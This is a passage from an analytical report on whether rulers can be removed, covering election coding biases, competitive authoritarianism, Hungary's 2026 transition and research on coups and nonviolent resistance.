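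Knutsen and Wig used several tests to see whether something like this happens in real data. In one, they recoded multiparty regimes without an alternation as democracies and re-estimated the relationship between democracy and growth, as the classification's creators had recommended. In another, they reconstructed "real-time" codings. A country may count as a dictatorship in data compiled in one year and as a democracy for that same year in a later edition, because its government has since lost an election. Comparing the codings shows how much the results depend on later information. The tests revealed the expected bias against democracy's effect on growth. Knutsen and Wig made similar arguments about civil wars and coups, but found fewer signs of bias there.

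It is easier to establish the direction of the bias than how much it matters in practice. According to *What can we learn about the effects of democracy using cross-national data*, the standard method can reliably detect an effect on national income only if democracy makes countries about 16 per cent richer or more. That is large compared with earlier estimates, including Knutsen and Wig's.

The coding rules could also affect estimates of how long democracies last. President Park of South Korea won an election in 1963 and assumed dictatorial powers nine years later, so Alvarez and colleagues count all nine years as dictatorship. The rule may well be right about Park. But when an elected government that has never lost abolishes elections, its whole tenure is coded as dictatorship, so the data show no democracy ending. Leaving out such cases makes democracies look more durable than they would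 to someone living in one and wondering whether it will last.

### When past handovers mislead

A past peaceful handover is better evidence that a country's rulers can lose, but it involved a different incumbent. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) summarises his longer article, *Acquiring the Habit of Changing Governments Through Elections*, which covers about 3,000 elections from 1788 to 2008. The United States had the first handover between parties in 1801. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had one.

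Przeworski divides history into periods in which a country held regular elections without a coup, civil war or other constitutional breakdown. Within such a period, it took an average of nine elections to reach the first handover to the opposition, 3.4 more to reach the second and another 2.3 to reach the third. First handovers are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose, and partly because those who do lose often refuse to leave. Przeworski argues that before the first handover, nobody knows whether a defeated ruler will be able to compete again or will end up in prison. Once a government has left and survived, the next one has less to fear and is more willing to risk real competition.

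The same pattern could arise without any learning. If half of all countries always replaced their government in 5 per cent of elections and the other half in 40 per cent, the average chance before any handover would be 22.5 per cent. A country that had just had its first handover would probably belong to the 40 per cent group, so the average chance among such countries would be about 36 per cent. The average would be higher because these countries were already more competitive, not because the first handover had changed them.

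Bas and Stone provide some evidence of an effect beyond this sorting. In their study of 932 elections between 1945 and 2008, the estimated chance that a defeated leader will step down is 23.5 percentage points higher if the previous incumbent left peacefully, with a margin of error of about eight points. The estimate controls for national income, political polarisation and whether the leader has a military background, but countries may differ in other ways that the model leaves out.

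Countries can also lose the habit of changing rulers through elections. Germany had three alternations before its elections stopped functioning in 1933, the Philippines had four before Marcos imposed martial law in 1972, and Chile had five before the coup of 1973. Przeworski finds that the observed risk of breakdown falls quickly with each alternation and reaches zero somewhere between five and nine, depending on whether one counts cases like France in 1940, where the breakdown followed a German invasion. This does not prove that countries with that many alternations are safe, because there are few of them and most are rich.

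The United States has had far more than nine alternations. After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump pressed officials to overturn the result, and his supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was meeting to certify it. He left office when his term ended. A dataset of alternations would record his departure as one more peaceful exit, with no sign that he had tried to stay.

Bas and Stone intend their probabilities to replace such yes-or-no codes. In their model, voters choose whether to keep the leader, and a leader who has lost chooses whether to go. When a leader stays, outsiders often can't tell whether the voters kept the leader or the leader refused to accept defeat, so the model estimates how likely each explanation is from what is known about the country and the leader. To help with this, Bas and Stone fix the answer in advance for some elections. They treat incumbents' victories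 in countries like Britain, Canada and the United States as genuine, and Zimbabwe's 2008 election as manipulated. That is reasonable, but it builds some judgement about which countries to trust into the model.

In the model, Vladimir Putin's estimated chance of stepping down if defeated was 36 per cent in 2000 and 44 per cent in 2004. Between those elections the Russian state took control of the main independent national television channels, which would lead most observers to lower their estimate. The model does not measure media control, but it does include income per head, which was rising quickly in Russia and is associated in the model with a greater willingness to leave.

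## Can rulers be voted out when elections are real but unfair?

Botswana's elections were reasonably clean on polling day, but its ruling party had much better access to money and the media than its rivals, and it abused state institutions to help itself. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), the political scientists Levitsky and Way considered the contest as a whole plainly unfair for these reasons. They classified Botswana as competitive authoritarian, a category they had introduced in *Elections Without Democracy* (2002). Such regimes lie between democracy and full dictatorship, and the opposition sometimes wins.

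A competitive authoritarian regime is a civilian government under which people widely see elections and other democratic institutions as the main way to gain power, but incumbents have a significant advantage because they heavily abuse the state. Levitsky and Way define a democracy as a system in which elections are free and fair, all adults can vote, the state protects civil liberties, and no army or clergy limits what elected leaders may do. They also require a reasonably level playing field between government and opposition. A competitive authoritarian regime fails to meet at least one of the requirements for free elections, civil liberties and a level playing field, and nearly all fail to meet the last.

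Under full authoritarianism, the opposition has no viable legal way to compete for executive power. Some of these regimes, such as China and Saudi Arabia, hold no national multiparty elections. Others, such as Egypt and Uzbekistan after the Cold War, held elections whose outcome nobody doubted. Levitsky and Way write that the rulers of a competitive authoritarian regime, by contrast, "are forced to sweat" on the eve of an election, because they might lose.

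This definition conflicts with the one behind the alternation rule, under which a country is democratic if its incumbents can lose elections. Levitsky and Way name fourteen countries, from Albania to Zimbabwe, where some elections between 1990 and 2008 were highly uncertain and incumbents sometimes lost, but they count none of them as democratic at the time. When judging reversibility, it helps to separate whether incumbents can lose from whether they compete fairly. The 2024 defeat of Botswana's ruling party shows that voters could remove it, but not that it had competed fairly.

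Incumbents have some advantage in every democracy, so the threshold for calling a regime competitive authoritarian must be high. Levitsky and Way call a playing field uneven only if incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, systematically benefit at the opposition's expense, and seriously handicap its ability to organise and compete. American congressional districts usually favour whoever holds the seat, but they don't meet this test because they help incumbents of both major parties. A claim that an old democracy like the United States had become competitive authoritarian would need evidence that one side was using the state against the other and doing serious damage.

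### How incumbents tilt the field

Money is the easiest advantage to measure. Mexico's ruling PRI reportedly illegally took $1 billion from the state in the early 1990s, and it admitted spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined in the 1994 election. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, owned a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. Governments can also deter people from donating to their opponents. Ukrainian tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed the opposition, and Ghana's government denied such businesses state contracts.

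Many of these governments leave newspapers alone and concentrate on television and radio, which reach far more people. In Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma, the head of the presidential administration, who owned one of the most popular stations, gave all the major stations orders on how to cover events. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence service paid private stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of opposition parties.

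Courts and electoral commissions are supposed to settle disputes impartially, but an incumbent who has filled them with loyalists can expect to win. In 1996 the Belarusian parliament began to impeach President Alexander Lukashenko, and the constitutional court stopped the process. In 2003 Venezuela's electoral authorities rejected signatures that opponents had collected for a referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez. The vote eventually took place, but the delay gave Chávez time to recover his popularity, and he won.

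Selective prosecution means enforcing ordinary laws against chosen targets. Levitsky and Way give the example of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Russian oil magnate who started funding the opposition in 2003. The authorities responded by charging him with tax offences, imprisoning him and seizing his company's assets. Such charges may be technically correct, but the government abuses its power by choosing whom to charge. Governments use libel suits in a similar way. By 1997, independent newspapers in Croatia had faced more than 230 government-sponsored suits. An editor who has seen a rival go bankrupt over one may decide not to print a story that could lead to another.

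Levitsky and Way treat the playing field as a separate test for two reasons. An election observer who arrives a week before the vote will miss much of the unfairness, and some of the worst advantages violate nobody's civil liberties. For example, when a president's friend buys a television station, journalists remain free to say what they like, but they may not be able to say it on television.

### How an opposition can still win

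An election remains competitive only if fraud stays within limits. Levitsky and Way estimate that fraud affected about 10 per cent of the vote in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, enough to alter the results but not enough to make voting pointless. They call an election noncompetitive if fraud is so massive that the official result has virtually no relation to what voters wanted, or if the government regularly excludes major candidates or prevents the opposition from campaigning in public.

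A simple calculation, made for this report, shows how quickly fraud can make it impossible to vote out an incumbent. Suppose there are two candidates and officials add fake ballots for the incumbent. If f is the fake share of all ballots counted, the challenger needs more than 0.5/(1 − f) of the genuine votes to win.

| Fake share of the count | Genuine votes the challenger needs |
| --- | --- |
| None | Over 50% |
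| 10% | Over 56% |
| 20% | Over 62% |
| 40% | Over 83% |
| 50% | Cannot win |

A popular challenger can overcome a handicap of 10 per cent, but hardly anyone could overcome one of 40 per cent, even though voters would still have a choice on the ballot paper. The real handicap is larger than the table shows, because biased television and unequal spending also reduce the challenger's share of the genuine votes.

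Elections are the main way an opposition can win, but it can also challenge the government through parliaments, courts and the media. In 1997 Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against Fujimori's bid for a third term, but he gained control over the judicial and electoral authorities and ran again in 2000. Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled against the government's seizure of farmland in 2000, but the seizures continued. A court victory can embarrass a ruler and rally his opponents, but it seldom removes him unless someone with more power enforces it.

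A ruler who faces a serious challenge can either close parliament or steal the election, which may bring isolation abroad and conflict at home, or follow the rules and perhaps lose. Cheating openly is riskier for him than for a dictator who never held elections, because he has let the opposition organise legally and told everyone that elections decide who governs.

### The fate of 35 regimes

Levitsky and Way studied all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995 and followed them to the end of 2008. Fourteen were in sub-Saharan Africa, and the rest were in Asia, the Americas, Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

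| Outcome by 2008 | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Became democratic | 15 | Ghana, Mexico, Serbia, Taiwan |
| Incumbents lost power at least once, but without lasting democracy | 10 | Georgia, Kenya, Malawi, Zambia |
| Incumbents or their chosen successors stayed | 10 | Botswana, Malaysia, Russia, Zimbabwe |

Incumbents lost power at some point in 25 of the 35 countries, or 71 per cent, including all 15 that became democratic. These figures overstate what elections alone achieved, since some rulers fell to protest or revolt. They also cover up to eighteen years, so they don't directly measure an incumbent's odds of losing any one election.

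Nineteen of the 35 regimes stayed competitive authoritarian for at least fifteen years, about as long as Chile's military regime lasted. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had predicted that a partly liberalised dictatorship could not last, writing that "the halfway house does not stand." Some of the 19 regimes lasted through several changes of ruler. New governments inherited an uneven playing field and politicised institutions, and many of them found these useful. Soon after Malawians voted out the dictator Hastings Banda in 1994, a journalist there complained about the radio: "Before it was Banda, Banda, Banda – every day. Now it is Muluzi, Muluzi, Muluzi."

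Levitsky and Way explain the different outcomes first by a country's linkage to the West, meaning the density of its ties with the United States and the European Union, such as trade, travel, aid and education. Where linkage was high, abuses quickly became news abroad, and many people at home had something to lose from isolation. No authoritarian government in a high-linkage country stayed in power through 2008, and nearly every change of government in these countries led to democracy.

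Where linkage was low, the ruler's own organisation mattered more. A cohesive party keeps ambitious colleagues from defecting, and a strong state can steal an election or break up a protest. Rulers with either usually survived, as in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but those with neither were vulnerable even to weak opponents. Their survival then often depended on Western leverage, meaning how vulnerable the country was to outside pressure. Russia was too important for Western governments to coerce, while governments that depended on Western aid were more likely to fall. Their successors were often authoritarian too. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that their theory does not predict the democracies that emerged in Benin, Ghana and Ukraine.

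The pattern is impressive, but its cause is hard to isolate. Many of the high-linkage countries were in Eastern Europe, where the European Union made full democracy a condition of membership. The prospect of joining might have changed a government's behaviour even if its citizens had few other ties to the West.

Later events also weakened the case for linkage. Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, followed the same 35 countries to 2019 and again counted fifteen democracies, but not the same fifteen. Five of the fifteen countries that had become democratic by 2008 had slipped back by 2019. Benin, Mali, North Macedonia and Serbia were competitive authoritarian again, and Nicaragua had become a full dictatorship. Three of the five were in the two regions where ties to the West had seemed most protective.

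Levitsky and Way reply that the ties remained but Western governments had become much less able and willing to use them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because ties would then protect democracy only when Western governments care enough to act.

Levitsky and Way counted 32 competitive authoritarian regimes worldwide in 2019, 21 of them in Africa. Many of their rulers tolerated opposition because they lacked the soldiers, officials and party discipline to suppress it, a situation Levitsky and Way call "pluralism by default". Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, faced a similar limit in late 2018, when he declared martial law after a Russian naval attack. The declaration would have postponed an election, but even some of his own allies objected. He had to amend it, and then lost the election by a wide margin.

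Some rulers can be voted out only because they are too weak to prevent it, and that can change when they get stronger. In the 1990s, international pressure forced Hun Sen's government in Cambodia to legalise the opposition and hold competitive elections. When that pressure declined and China began to support him, he banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders.

### How often incumbents lose

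*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, by Hern and Jacob, covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was eroding democracy, or the incumbent's party, sought re-election. The incumbents lost 30 of them. They lost 22 of 54 elections (41 per cent) where the country was still a democracy and 8 of 51 (16 per cent) in autocracies.

If the 16 per cent risk of losing were the same in every election and each result were independent, a ruler who stood in four elections would have about an even chance of losing at least once. But the risk varies a great deal between rulers, and those who survive two or three elections are probably the hardest to beat. The figures also cover only elections held while democracy was eroding, so they may not apply to regimes that have been authoritarian for decades.

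The gap between 41 and 16 per cent is large, but it does not measure how much unfair elections protect incumbents, because the two groups of countries differ in other ways. Results from early 2024 fit the same pattern. According to Freedom House's *A Turbulent Start to the Year of Global Elections* (2024), incumbents lost more often in countries it rates Free than in those it rates Partly Free, and autocrats went largely undefeated.

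Few autocrats lose at the polls, so holding competitive elections may not endanger them. Brownlee tested this in *Portents of Pluralism* by comparing competitive authoritarian regimes with other dictatorships, including those without elections, using data on 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004. Competitive authoritarian regimes were not significantly more likely than the others to lose power in a given year, but when they did, an electoral democracy was more likely to follow.

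This suggests that contested elections do more to improve what comes after a ruler than to increase the chance of removing him. A country with legal opposition parties, experienced candidates and voters who expect a choice can build on these when the old government falls. The same countries might also have had better prospects for other reasons, such as a stronger opposition, which Brownlee's measure of competitiveness partly reflects.

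Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied elections between 1990 and 2007 and found that elections in competitive regimes led to democracy more often than elections in hegemonic ones, where the outcome is not in doubt. Competitive regimes had this advantage only when opposition parties formed an electoral coalition, or when outside governments and organisations made benefits conditional on reform. Neither changes of government nor cleaner voting explained the difference between the two kinds of regime.

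The finding gives opposition parties a good reason to cooperate, but some of these coalitions may have been a sign of the ruler's weakness as well as a cause of his defeat. Rival politicians are more willing to stand behind a single candidate when the ruler already looks beatable, and foreign governments may apply pressure where they expect it to work.

### Nicaragua and Hungary

Nicaragua shows how a ruler who was once voted out can return to office and keep voters from removing him again. Daniel Ortega lost a competitive election in 1990 and left office, and the country became democratic. He won the presidency back in 2006. Two years later, the authorities stripped one opposition party of its legal status and replaced the leader of another with an Ortega loyalist. In 2009 a packed Supreme Court overturned the constitutional ban on re-election. Ortega won again in 2011, but observers could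 not verify the results.

A constitutional reform in 2014 allowed Ortega unlimited terms, and in 2016 the main opposition force lost its seats in the legislature. When Nicaraguans protested in 2018, the government's repression left hundreds dead. Levitsky and Way now class both Nicaragua and Venezuela as fully authoritarian. Venezuela's subsidised oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid had helped Ortega resist foreign pressure. It is hard to identify the step after which voters could no longer have removed him. His peaceful departure in 1990 was also poor evidence of what he would do if he returned to power.

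Hungary had been a stable democracy for two decades when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. His government packed the Constitutional Court, gained control of the state broadcasters and much of the private media, and redrew electoral districts in its own favour. Levitsky and Way put Hungary on their 2019 list of competitive authoritarian regimes.

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's conservative party, Tisza. *Hungary’s Magyar to amend the constitution to remove President Tamás Sulyok* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) called it an overwhelming victory, which included the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Orbán gave up office after sixteen years, and Magyar became prime minister.

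Orbán's own electoral rules made his defeat larger. According to Antena 3's *Președintele Ungariei refuză să plece și atacă noul guvern*, they turned fairly small leads in votes into huge majorities of seats. Such rules protect a ruler only while his party is the largest, and they magnify his loss once another party overtakes it.

Many officials appointed under Orbán kept their posts after the election. The Irish Times' *Hungary’s new prime minister to remove president and other ‘Orbán puppets’* (2026) lists those Magyar asked to resign, including President Tamás Sulyok, the head of the Constitutional Court, and the leaders of the state audit office and the media regulator. Magyar promised to keep the central bank governor, also an Orbán appointee, to protect the bank's independence. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but a president can refuse to sign a law and send it to the Constitutional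 Court. Orbán's appointees could therefore slow the new government's laws but not block them completely.

Sulyok refused to resign. In July parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment that ended his term. Fidesz boycotted the vote. Sulyok signed the amendment after Magyar warned that he would face impeachment if he did not. According to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026), the amendment also restores the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws, again requires its judges to retire at 70, and creates an office with strong powers to investigate corruption. It also bars anyone from sitting in parliament for more than twelve years, which will keep several prominent Fidesz politicians out of the next election.

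Sulyok accused Tisza of trying to concentrate more power in sixteen weeks than Fidesz had in sixteen years. Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of parliament, replied that Sulyok had never defended checks and balances while Orbán was dismantling them. The removal may have been unlawful even if Hajdu is right about Sulyok's record. According to ABC Color's *El Parlamento húngaro elegirá el martes al jefe del Estado* (2026), Amnesty International said the removal lacked the necessary legal guarantees.

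The amendment places a real check on Magyar's government by letting a court review the budget. Its twelve-year limit applies to every party but mainly hurts the one that has just lost. In Levitsky and Way's unstable regimes, the new rulers also came to power by defeating an authoritarian government, which is a reason to watch what Tisza does with the offices it fills.

Orbán's power was an intermediate case of reversibility, because an election removed him without violence even though he had tilted it in his favour. Outside observers could not be sure he would leave peacefully until he lost in April 2026, because a narrow defeat might have tempted him to contest the result.

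Removing the system Orbán built was harder than voting him out, and how much harder depended on how many seats Magyar's party won. Changing Hungary's constitution takes a two-thirds majority, or 133 of parliament's 199 votes. With 120 seats, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but President Sulyok could have stayed in office until his term ended in 2029 and repeatedly sent new laws to a court led by an Orbán loyalist.

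## How often do rebellion and mass resistance succeed?

When elections can't remove a ruler, his own colleagues are the most likely to do it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of the rest lost power.

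| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for a forced removal by any regime insider, whether or not soldiers take part. One of his examples is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The Soviet party's Central Committee formally approved that change, so telling a coup from a constitutional vote takes some judgement.

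The table also lists only one cause for each fall, although crowds and insiders often bring a ruler down together. In Romania in December 1989, protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force against protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days. In Sudan in April 2019, generals arrested President Omar al-Bashir after months of protest, and a researcher could reasonably record that as a coup. The figure of 11 per cent for popular uprisings therefore probably understates how often crowds helped bring down a ruler.

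Svolik calls a dictator an established autocrat once his allies can no longer credibly threaten to overthrow him. He expects such rulers to be rare, because a dictator has to get away with several power grabs while his allies could still stop him. Established autocrats usually leave office for reasons unconnected with their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi. Overthrow by insiders is the most common way dictators are removed, but it is unlikely under an established autocrat, so the people's own chances of rebelling successfully matter more.

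Removing a dictator often leaves his regime in place. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) gives Egypt as an example. After Islamists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime continued. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 did end a regime, but clerics replaced it with a new dictatorship.

Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in dictatorships since the Second World War ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another dictatorship. So out of 100 leadership changes, about 55 left the same regime in power, at least 23 brought in a different dictatorship, and at most 22 led to democracy. Counting every change of leader as the end of a regime underestimates the stability of dictatorships by about half, according to Geddes and colleagues,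 while counting only transitions to democracy makes them look twice as durable as they are.

### What counts as a campaign, and as success

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (published as an article in 2008 and expanded into a book in 2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. By their count, 53 per cent of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. These figures surprised many political scientists, who had assumed that rebels take up arms because arms work better.

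In this study, a campaign is a continuous series of observable actions in pursuit of a political objective. It has recognisable leaders and often a name, so a spontaneous riot doesn't count. Nearly all the campaigns sought to end a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth left out the American civil rights movement because it had none of these goals.

They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods like strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, and as violent if it used significant violence. Most of the violent campaigns came from lists of wars, and the main list included only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

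Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. If it won only a large concession, they counted it as a limited success. One of their examples is a dictator's replacement without a free election, so the 53 per cent excludes some campaigns that removed a ruler.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count through 2019. By then, 565 of the 628 campaigns had finished.

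| Outcome of finished campaigns, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent | Violent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The newer figures use a different time limit. A campaign succeeds only if the government falls, or the territory becomes independent, within a year of the campaign's peak. This can change whether a long struggle counts as a success. Membership of Solidarity, the Polish trade union, peaked in 1981, when the government imposed martial law and banned it. Read strictly, the one-year limit would count Solidarity as a failure, although its candidates swept the partly free election of June 1989. Under the older limit, it succeeded if the campaign lasted until 1989.

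Both sets of figures also combine campaigns against domestic rulers with campaigns against foreign occupiers. An occupying army can go home and a colonial power can give up one colony, but a dictator who gives up power may have nowhere safe to go. The overall rates are therefore only a rough guide to the chance of removing a domestic ruler.

### From crowds to defections

Stephan and Chenoweth explain the success of nonviolent campaigns mainly by the number and variety of people who join them. Few people are willing to fight in a guerrilla army, but many more can stay home from work, boycott a shop or join a march. A large movement disrupts the economy, and it is likely to include relatives, neighbours and customers of the people the ruler depends on.

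The ruler then has to make concessions or use force. Shooting at unarmed people can bring larger crowds onto the streets and make the regime's supporters doubt it. A government can more easily justify shooting at guerrillas, because they shoot back.

The last step is defection, when people the ruler needs stop cooperating with him. A soldier has less reason to fear a movement that is not trying to kill him, so he risks less by changing sides. Serbian security forces ignored orders to fire on demonstrators in 2000. In South Africa, white business owners began to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions had hurt them. Professional associations and unions stopped cooperating with Sudan's government in 2019. A ruler whose orders nobody carries out has lost power, whatever office he still claims. (Automated security forces could weaken this mechanism, since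 it requires rulers to depend on people who can refuse.)

The evidence for the last step is fairly good. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. But soldiers may also desert because they see that the ruler is about to fall, and in those cases defection is partly a result of the campaign's success.

The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections by soldiers and police than violent ones, but found no significant effect. They suggest that their measure missed defections by officials and civilians, which mattered in many of the revolutions of 1989. That is plausible, but the evidence linking nonviolence to defection still comes largely from individual cases.

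Repression may not usually backfire, either. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reran the main analyses from the 2011 book. In one of the most detailed, which pools violent and nonviolent campaigns, those that met violent repression had roughly 80 per cent lower odds of success than those that did not. Violent repression seems to help rulers more often than it hurts them, although the cases where it backfires are more famous.

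### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists often quote a simpler claim from this research, that no government has survived a campaign that mobilised at least 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) says the figure describes past movements and does not guarantee that a future movement of the same size will win.

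At least one movement passed the threshold and still lost. More than 6 per cent of Bahrain's population took part in the protests that began there in 2011, and the monarchy crushed them. The opposition could not bring about the defections that usually make large protests effective. Most of the protesters were Shia, while the police included many Sunnis recruited from abroad, who had few ties to the crowd. Saudi troops also came to the monarchy's aid.

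The threshold isn't necessary either. Most of the nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 per cent.

Many more people normally support a movement than join it in the streets, which is why Chenoweth, in a passage quoted by Commons Library, calls mass participation "the tip of the iceberg". Organisers who concentrate on getting 3.5 per cent of the population to one march might therefore reach that number without the wider support that used to come with it. People are also more willing to march when the ruler already looks weak, so the ruler's weakness may explain some of the apparent effect of large crowds.

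### Why success has become less common

In the 1990s about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. From 2010 to the end of 2019, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and 8 per cent of violent campaigns did.

One success and one failure since then both fit the theory of defection. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina had governed since 2009, and the main opposition party boycotted the election she won in January 2024. That summer, student protests against job quotas grew into a mass movement to remove her. The police and her supporters killed hundreds of people, but on 5 August the army refused to shoot at crowds marching on the capital, and she fled to India. Protesters had burned police stations, so anyone adding Bangladesh to the dataset would have to decide whether the campaign was mainly nonviolent.

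In Belarus, President Lukashenko claimed 80 per cent of the vote in August 2020. Crowds of more than 100,000 marched through Minsk on several Sundays, and workers at some state factories went on strike. But few police officers or soldiers changed sides, and Vladimir Putin announced that he had a Russian police force ready to help. Police detained tens of thousands of people over the following months, and Lukashenko stayed in power.

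Chenoweth considers several explanations for the lower success rate.

- The surviving regimes may be unusually well entrenched, since many have beaten earlier challenges.
- Governments may have learned how to divide movements, for instance by infiltrating them and provoking them into violence before they have broad support.
- The United States has retreated from promoting democracy, so rulers may have less to fear from foreign criticism.
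- Campaigns have become smaller. On average their peak participation was 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. They have also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience.

Chenoweth finds the last explanation the most convincing. They note that observers call a regime resilient until it falls and then decide it was weak all along. They also note that foreign governments have historically mattered less than participation and defections.

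The explanations are hard to separate, though, because the size of a campaign depends partly on the government. A government that gets better at infiltration and surveillance will also face smaller crowds.

Another possibility is that people now attempt campaigns with worse prospects. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade. If half of the earlier campaigns succeeded and a third of the later ones do, the number of successes may have risen only from 30 to 32 while the rate fell, as we would expect if most of the extra campaigns were unlikely to succeed. More attempts would not explain all of the decline, however, because they would not by themselves make the average campaign half as large.

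Movements that demand democracy seem to have done even worse. About 90 per cent have failed since 2010, according to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, where Chenoweth works. The figure probably differs so much from the one-third success rate because it covers only some campaigns and defines success more strictly. In the larger dataset, toppling a president can count as success even if no democracy follows.

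### Does nonviolence really work better?

Several researchers have challenged the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns, mainly because failed nonviolent campaigns are easy to miss. A war that kills thousands gets into the record whoever wins, but a few weeks of unsuccessful strikes may not. Dworschak reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq searched for South American campaigns missing from the original data and found thirteen. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the first version of the data did omit some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including them.

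Dworschak tested how much such omissions could matter. He reproduced the numbers from the eight statistical models that the 2011 book used to compare the two kinds of campaign. In three of the models, nonviolence had no significant effect of its own. The book marked those results as highly significant, with a footnote explaining that this referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

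He then took the most detailed model in which the effect was still significant and added one invented nonviolent campaign that failed, modelled on real failures that the analysis had left out because of missing data. He repeated this 10,000 times with different invented campaigns. In most runs, the effect was no longer significant even by a lenient standard.

The original result only just met the standard, so that is less dramatic than it sounds. The uncertainty of the original estimate is more informative. Dworschak's replication implies that nonviolent campaigns had about 2.6 times the odds of success of violent ones, but the 95 per cent range runs from slightly lower odds to more than seven times the odds. The range is this wide partly because the model could use only 134 of the 323 campaigns.

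The model may also underestimate the effect of nonviolence because it controls for the number of participants, and attracting more participants is supposed to be the main advantage of nonviolent campaigns. When Dworschak removed that control, the estimated effect grew and held up better when failed campaigns were added to the data, though unmeasured differences between the campaigns could still explain it.

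The simple success rates are harder to overturn. The rate for nonviolent campaigns in the 2020 data would fall from 51 to 26 per cent only if researchers had missed about 96 failures for every 100 finished campaigns they counted. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a similar test in their book and found that even a very large number of missing failures would not make violence look more successful than nonviolence. But simple rates don't show that nonviolence caused the difference, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance.

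In a working paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further than Dworschak. They argue that the book misreports some results in ways that favour its argument, and that the available evidence gives no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Dworschak likewise thinks the two methods may be about equally effective, which would still be a good reason to choose the one that kills fewer people.

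### Dictatorships that never face a campaign

Judging whether a particular ruler can be removed requires knowing how likely a campaign is to start, as well as how often campaigns succeed. Chenoweth explained in a talk published by Harvard Kennedy School that the nonviolent campaigns in the data had already mobilised about 1,000 people and lasted more than a week. Getting that far would be extraordinarily difficult in North Korea. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they could not include campaigns crushed in their infancy, and call this the study's major limitation. They asked experts on nonviolent movements to look for missing failures, but that could not account for protests that people were too frightened to attempt.

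A success rate can be misleading even if researchers miss nothing. Suppose there are 200 dictatorships. Half are fragile and often face campaigns, while the other half are closed and almost never do.

| Over ten years | Fragile | Closed | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictatorships | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Campaigns that start | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Expected number of rulers removed | 24 | 0.1 | 24.1 |

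A researcher who recorded all 42 campaigns would correctly report that 57 per cent succeeded. But a campaign in a closed dictatorship would have only a 5 per cent chance of success, and the ruler of such a country would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing power to a campaign within the decade.

We can combine two of the datasets to estimate roughly how often popular uprisings remove dictators. Geddes and colleagues' data cover about 4,600 country-years of dictatorship, and Svolik counted 32 rulers who fell to popular uprisings, or about one for every 140 years of dictatorship. At that rate, a dictator who would otherwise rule for twenty years has about a 13 per cent chance of falling to an uprising, or 24 per cent if we add the rulers who stepped down under public pressure to democratise. These figures are approximate because the datasets cover slightly different countries and years.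 They are also averages, and the chance in a closed dictatorship is presumably much lower.

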